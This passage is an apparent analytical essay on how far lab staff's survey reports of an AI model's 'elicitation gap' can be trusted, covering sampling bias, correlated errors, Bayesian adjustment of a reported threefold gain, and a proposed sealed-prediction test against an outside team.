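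Self-selection can also lower an estimate. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think METR's second trial understated the speedup because developers who didn't want to work without AI stayed away. A survey on elicitation could similarly lose its best-informed respondents if they believe an honest answer would reveal a trade secret.

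Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 and followed up with five whose answers were surprising. This kind of follow-up corrects some errors and leaves others. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees believe a model could cross some threshold with a better scaffold, and that a tenth of those who believe this and a tenth of those who don't misread the question and give the opposite answer. Then 26 people say yes, 8 of them by mistake. If the company rechecks only those 26, it removes the 8 mistakes but misses the two people who mistakenly said no. Its final count is 18, which is closer to the true 20 than 26 was.

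If 50 of the 100 believe it, however, the mistakes cancel out and the first count is right. Rechecking only the yes answers lowers it to 45. The final count is too low in both cases, and an undercount is the worse error when the threshold concerns danger. Rechecking a random sample of the no answers as well would show how large the error is.

### What the employer publishes

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, including a regular staff survey. They expect companies to willingly share strong results on research benchmarks because these help with marketing and recruiting, but warn that weak results may go unpublished.

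It is less obvious which result a company would want to publish about the elicitation gap. A large gap means customers can expect the product to improve without a new model. It also weakens a safety report's argument that a model is below a danger threshold, because a better scaffold might take the model over it. So a company has reason to publish staff answers that suggest a large gap for a product and a small one for a dangerous capability, and every published answer could still be honest.

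Money adds to the pressure. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and NDTV says the sale could be the largest of its kind ever. An employee who owns shares could give a biased report without lying, just by hearing more about the successes than about the failures.

### How many opinions a survey contains

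Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff thought Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold for replacing a junior researcher. If the 16 were an independent random sample of comparable staff, and a share p of all such staff would have said yes, the chance of getting no yes answers is (1 − p)^16. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 17%, so the result is compatible with as many as 17% of such staff thinking the model met the threshold. Leaving out the person who never directly answered raises that figure to 18%.

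That 17% is a limit on the share of people who hold an opinion, not the chance that the opinion is wrong. A larger sample would do little to reduce that chance if everyone relies on the same misleading evidence.

Colleagues share a lot of evidence because they use the same tools, read the same internal posts and discuss the same impressive runs. Anthropic's productivity polls probably made this worse. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, according to Brinsa, and colleagues can usually see each other's reactions before adding their own.

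The formula for repeated attempts at one task also applies to survey answers. If the errors in any two people's answers have a correlation of r, n answers are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. If r were 0.5, their average would be worth about 1.9 independent answers, and adding more people could never raise that above 2. The same correlation would raise the 17% limit for the earlier survey to around 70% or 80%, depending on the exact model. Nobody has measured r for these surveys, but even at 0.1 the 18 answers would be worth only 6.7 independent ones.

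METR and Redwood Research disagree about whom to ask. METR recommended that Anthropic ask more people. Redwood Research wrote in a post that it was less interested in an unbiased sample than in employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about them in some detail. If employees' errors are strongly correlated, the second approach seems better for estimating the size of an effect, because asking a hundredth colleague adds almost nothing. A larger sample is still useful for finding someone who has seen something the others haven't.

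### Adjusting a report of "three times"

A reader who already has a rough estimate of the gap can combine it with the engineer's figure. The numbers in this example are invented. Gaps expressed as multiples are easiest to work with as natural logarithms, because doubling and halving are then changes of equal size.

Before hearing the report, the reader's best guess for the gap is a factor of 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. This means the gap has about a two-thirds chance of being between roughly 1 and 1.75. The reader also believes that such reports typically overstate the gap by a factor of 1.5, and that individual reports vary around that factor with a standard deviation of 0.5.

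The first step is to divide the reported 3 by 1.5, which gives 2. The corrected report then gets a weight that depends on how noisy it is compared with the reader's own guess:

weight = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.09 / 0.34 ≈ 0.26.

The new estimate is 26% of the way from 1.3 to 2 on the log scale:

ln 1.3 + 0.26 × (ln 2 − ln 1.3) ≈ 0.376,

which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. The report of a threefold gap has moved the estimate from 1.3 to 1.5, and the uncertainty has hardly changed, with the standard deviation falling from 0.30 to 0.26.

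In practice, nobody knows how much reports of the elicitation gap typically inflate it. The factor of 1.5 matches how far developers overestimated their own speedup in METR's 2025 trial, but that was a different quantity. If 1.5 is only a best guess, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logs, reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 4 times the truth. This adds another 0.25 to the denominator, and the weight falls to 0.15.

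| What the reader believes about inflation | Estimate after one report of 3 | Estimate after 18 reports that average 3 |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 1.62 | 2.68 |
| It is exactly 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| It is probably about 1.5, but could be far from it | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| It is exactly 3 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

When the inflation is uncertain, 17 extra reports raise the estimate only from 1.39 to 1.45. All 18 people share the same unknown inflation, which makes up half the variance of their errors, so together their reports are as informative as 1.9 independent opinions. A reader who knew the inflation factor would learn slightly more from a single report than a reader who didn't would learn from all 18.

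In the last row, a report of a threefold gap lowers the estimate, because people who typically exaggerate by a factor of 3 would say "three times" when there was no gap. The result also depends on the starting guess of 1.3. The earlier scaffold comparisons range from almost no effect to very large effects, so reasonable readers could start from quite different guesses.

### Lab staff and outsiders

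Lab staff have evidence that would change any outsider's initial estimate of the elicitation gap. They know how much the company's private scaffolds add, how its models perform at budgets no customer would pay for, and which techniques it tried and abandoned. They may also know whether the next model achieves the same gain without the scaffold.

Even outsiders with unusual access see less than lab staff do. METR based its assessment of Anthropic on records and interviews, and according to Brinsa it neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR's account, quoted by thezvi, acknowledges that the roughly 15 interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. METR's view of what might hold back further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, which is a good reason to be cautious about the views of outsiders who had no such access.

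Knowing more doesn't always settle the question, though. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Secrecy therefore explains only part of the public's uncertainty about Anthropic.

Outsiders have less reason to want a particular answer, but they are not completely independent. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it needs access and tokens for its work, and NDTV notes that AI companies have given it both. An outsider who sells scaffolds, or who has warned for years about hidden capabilities, has a different stake in the answer.

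Independence can make up for some lack of knowledge. Suppose an insider's error has a variance of 1 and an outsider's has a variance of 2. Suppose also that insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, while outsiders' have a correlation of only 0.1 because they work in different places with different tools. The average of five outsiders then has an error variance of 2 × 1.4/5, or 0.56, and the average of 18 insiders has 9.5/18, or 0.53. The five outsiders are nearly as informative, so it makes sense to ask some of each. The benefit disappears if the outsiders all got their opinion from the same source, such as a post on X.

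METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about gains from AI, because they are closer to being experts on the effects of AI spending than individual users are. For the elicitation gap, the closest equivalents are probably staff who have run many models through many scaffolds. A researcher who uses one model in one tool all day knows well how that model behaves there but has little basis for comparison.

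### What a report can establish

If lab staff can name a technique, their report is good evidence that it exists, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. One engineer's specific suggestion can be worth testing even without a measurement, when a hundred colleagues have never thought of it.

Staff are also well placed to report where a model fails. They see it misread a result or abandon a task halfway, and they can save the record of the run. But it is much easier to show that a model fails at a task than that no scaffold could fix the failure, which is a claim about the upper bound of its capability. Failed fixes are evidence that similar fixes will fail too, but they provide little evidence about different kinds of fixes.

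Reports of the gap's size fall between these in reliability. An engineer who has compared two scaffolds on the same tasks can give a useful rough figure for those tasks, but a general figure for what a model gains from better elicitation, across tasks and methods, is mostly a guess.

One commenter under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* finds it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation effort would make models much more helpful for building bioweapons, and concludes that models anyone can download are more dangerous than they seem. That is a good reason to test such a model with that much elicitation before publishing it, but a developer can't use it to set a safety margin because the commenter doesn't estimate how much more helpful the model would be. The commenter also doubts that the overhang has grown recently. That claim is harder to support because it compares the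 current gap with an earlier one, and nobody has measured either.

### Testing the predictions

The example had to use an invented inflation factor, but researchers could measure the real one. They would ask staff to predict a model's score under improved elicitation, have an outside team try to achieve that score, and compare the prediction with the team's result.

The question would have to specify the model, its current score and the effort allowed. For example, staff could predict the time horizon the model will reach after three experienced engineers spend six weeks working on its scaffold and prompts, with a stated token budget and no further training. Each person would give a best estimate, a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the result, and the techniques they expect to work. A third party would keep the answers sealed until the test was over.

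The outside team would develop its setup on one set of tasks and take the final score from another set that neither the team nor the company had seen. The tasks would need to be hard enough to show the full effect of a much better setup. The company could lend the team its private scaffolds under a confidentiality agreement, since the aim is to find out how well the model can perform, not how well outsiders can rediscover the company's methods.

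Suppose staff predict gains of 3, 2 and 1.5 times in three such tests, and the team achieves 1.5, 1.6 and 1.2. The predictions were too high by factors of 2, 1.25 and 1.25, which have a geometric mean of about 1.5. With enough tests, this mean would give the typical inflation, and the scatter around it would give the noise. If staff judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of the results should fall within their 80% ranges. It would also help to compare their predictions with a simple rule, such as assuming that every model gains as much as the average earlier one. If staff can't predict better than that rule, there is little reason to ask them how large the gain will be.

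Asking more people about the same test wouldn't help much, because eighteen colleagues who predict one result provide only one check on the error they all share. The study would need many combinations of models and tasks. That would be expensive, but companies already do much of this work when they prepare a model for release, and recording predictions first would add almost no extra work.

The outside team's score is itself only a lower bound on what the model can do. If staff predict a threefold gain and the team achieves a 1.5-fold gain, the team may have missed the right technique. Fixing the team's effort in advance helps, because staff are then predicting what that team will achieve rather than what is possible in principle. The company's own engineers could also attempt the unseen tasks under the same limits, with the higher score counting. Even so, the test would measure only how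 well staff predict ordinary progress in elicitation, not how well they predict a breakthrough.

Two of METR's ideas come fairly close to this design. METR would like to survey the same people again in later years and compare their forecasts with what they then report. This would reveal inconsistency, but it would miss anyone who overestimates by the same factor every year. METR has also run a pilot that gave participants a fixed research task and randomly assigned them one of two models. Giving everyone the same model and randomly assigning the scaffold instead would measure how much people's work benefits from better elicitation, and participants could predict the difference before they start.

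Companies may not want to reveal techniques that work. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing commercially sensitive measures with only a small group, such as auditors or key government officials. A similar arrangement could keep the techniques private while making the predictions and scores public. Readers would still have to trust the outside team's account of how it got the scores, but they would no longer have to guess how much the staff exaggerate.
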